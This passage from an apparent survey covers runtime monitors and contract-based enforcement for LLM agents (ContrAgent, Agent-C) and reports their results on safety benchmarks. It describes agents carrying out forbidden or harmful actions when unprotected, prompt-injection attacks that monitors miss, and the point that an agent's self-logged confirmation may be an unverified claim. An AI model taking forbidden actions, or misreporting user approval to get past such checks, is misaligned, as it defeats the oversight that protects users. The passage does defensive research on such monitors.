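Kekatos and colleagues conclude that R-Judge marks the limit of what structural rules can detect. Results from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* suggest that the limit is higher. The paper's system, ContrAgent, found 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The five general rules found 24%, and 62% of their alarms were correct. ContrAgent also checks rules without a language model, but its predicates can search for patterns in arguments, tool results and messages.

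ContrAgent's rules came from R-Judge's list of risk types, so they may do worse on risks outside that list. The records ContrAgent missed were again those whose harm depends on meaning. Pattern matching can detect an account number in a message, but not whether advice is sound. That requires a person or a model-judged predicate, which has its own errors.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

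A monitor that reads finished logs can only report a violation. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is producing a call. One of its rules for a retail agent says that before opening an order, the agent must have identified the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C enforces its rules in four steps:

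1. The model writes a tool call with its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver checks whether the run, with this call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call before it takes effect, and the model writes another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call. It doesn't have the access to do this with commercial models, so it has to prompt them again. In a test with Qwen3-8B, going back used 24% to 40% fewer input tokens than prompting again.

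The table shows the share of ordinary τ-bench tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule:

| Model | Retail, unprotected | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, unprotected | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The weaker model gained far more than the stronger ones. Agent-C also reached 100% conformance in every test, though this figure has the same limits as Soteria's. In 17 retail tasks where the user asked for something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29% of cases without protection and in none with Agent-C.

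These results depended on better records as well as on the solver. For example, the retail refund rule depends on how the customer paid, which earlier calls in a run may not show. Agent-C therefore queries the order data and stores the answer with the call. This works if no other process changes the data between the query and the call.

Kamath and colleagues also added a tool called `action_confirmed` that only records the user's approval in the trace. This makes confirmation rules checkable from tool calls alone, which Soteria's traces did not allow. But the agent calls the tool itself, so the entry is only the agent's report that the user confirmed, and verifying that report requires the conversation.

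### Contracts between an agent and its environment

ContrAgent's rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. A contract for the paying agent could assume that the bank's transaction lookup works and guarantee that the agent pays only known payees. If the lookup fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption instead of a violation by the agent. To make this distinction, the record has to separate what the agent controls, such as calls and arguments, from what it receives, such as tool results and permissions.

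*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports a live test on customer-service procedures in seven domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. However, the weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks with the contracts.

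The same paper tests whether wrong labels or missing rules cause more misses. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught 75.1%. Making the most influential predicate perfectly accurate raised this to only 75.4%, so the paper attributes the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. Labelling was easy here because it mostly depended on whether a call had succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught only 55% of unsafe recorded runs, so the 98% in the live test doesn't mean they can recognise almost every violation.

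ContrAgent also did well on recorded AgentDojo runs. Against the benchmark's main attack on GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and blocked only one harmless task that the unprotected agent had completed. Those figures look much better than the payee rule's, but unlike that rule, ContrAgent had a list of legitimate targets for each task, taken partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company could give its paying agent a similar list only if someone knew in advance who should be paid in each task. Across all the models tested, 82% of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's reply.

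A detailed record can also draw attention to violations that harm nobody. On τ²-Bench, ContrAgent checked 37 policy rules, excluding any that needed facts from the database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never did so without a violation. The main reason was a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in at least 97% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts without a violation rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. The number of violations is therefore hard to interpret unless the rules are ranked by the harm they prevent.

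### Which logics are in use

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. Thirteen use temporal logic, nine use heuristics such as a language model acting as judge, four use automata and four use theorem proving. Only one uses a probabilistic method, although language-model agents behave randomly. These counts are approximate because a later check found ten relevant papers that the search had missed.

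Most of the temporal-logic systems use linear temporal logic, which describes single runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the basic form, predicates are either true or false at each step, but the known-payee rule also requires comparing the payee in one event with those in earlier events. First-order temporal logic can do this because its formulas can include "for every payee". MonPoly uses a first-order logic with time limits. Dantas and colleagues list Agent-C under linear temporal logic, but Kamath and colleagues describe its language as closer to first-order temporal logic.

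ContrAgent keeps its formulas simple and handles data in the predicates. A predicate can test whether an argument equals a stored value or whether a refund is at most $42. This makes the formulas easier to compile into a monitor, but it moves part of the rule into the labelling function. Reviewers then have to read the predicate definitions, because the formula alone doesn't show what the agent may do.

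Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for perfect conformance in narrow domains as very uncertain because it comes from two studies. They also describe a τ-bench study in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often got stuck. Agent-C did better even with the small Qwen3-8B, which completed 42% of retail tasks without a violation. This may be because Agent-C makes the model write another call, but the two studies used different models and rules.

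### More detailed rules or better records

When a rule gives the wrong verdict, its writers can compare that run with a similar one that should get the opposite verdict. Where the difference between the two runs lies determines what they need to change:

| Where the difference lies | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the record, but the rule ignores it | Refine the rule | The payee's account number |
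| In an event or fact that the record omits | Add a field or a lookup | The time of an approval |
| In a decision nobody had a chance to make | Change the workflow | A user who can't approve a payment |
| In the meaning of text | Add a model-judged predicate or human review | Dangerous advice in an email |

Refining the rule is usually the easiest fix, but it works only in the first case, because a more elaborate formula can't recover an approval missing from the record.

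Detailed rules and better records also work well together. The known-payee rule still blocks a new supplier's first invoice, and asking a person to approve every payment would be tedious. The company could require approval only for unknown payees:

$$\Box\,\forall p,a\,\bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p,a) \rightarrow (\blacklozenge\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p) \vee \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(p,a))\bigr)$$

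This would have interrupted the user in 6 of the 25 harmless GPT-4o banking runs, compared with 11 if every transfer needed approval. The payee's history limits how often the agent has to ask, and the approval field lets the monitor use the user's answer.

A company that has to choose whether to improve its rules or its records first has good reason to start with the records. It can rewrite a rule next year and test it on this year's runs, but it can't go back and add times, approvals or account states that nobody recorded.
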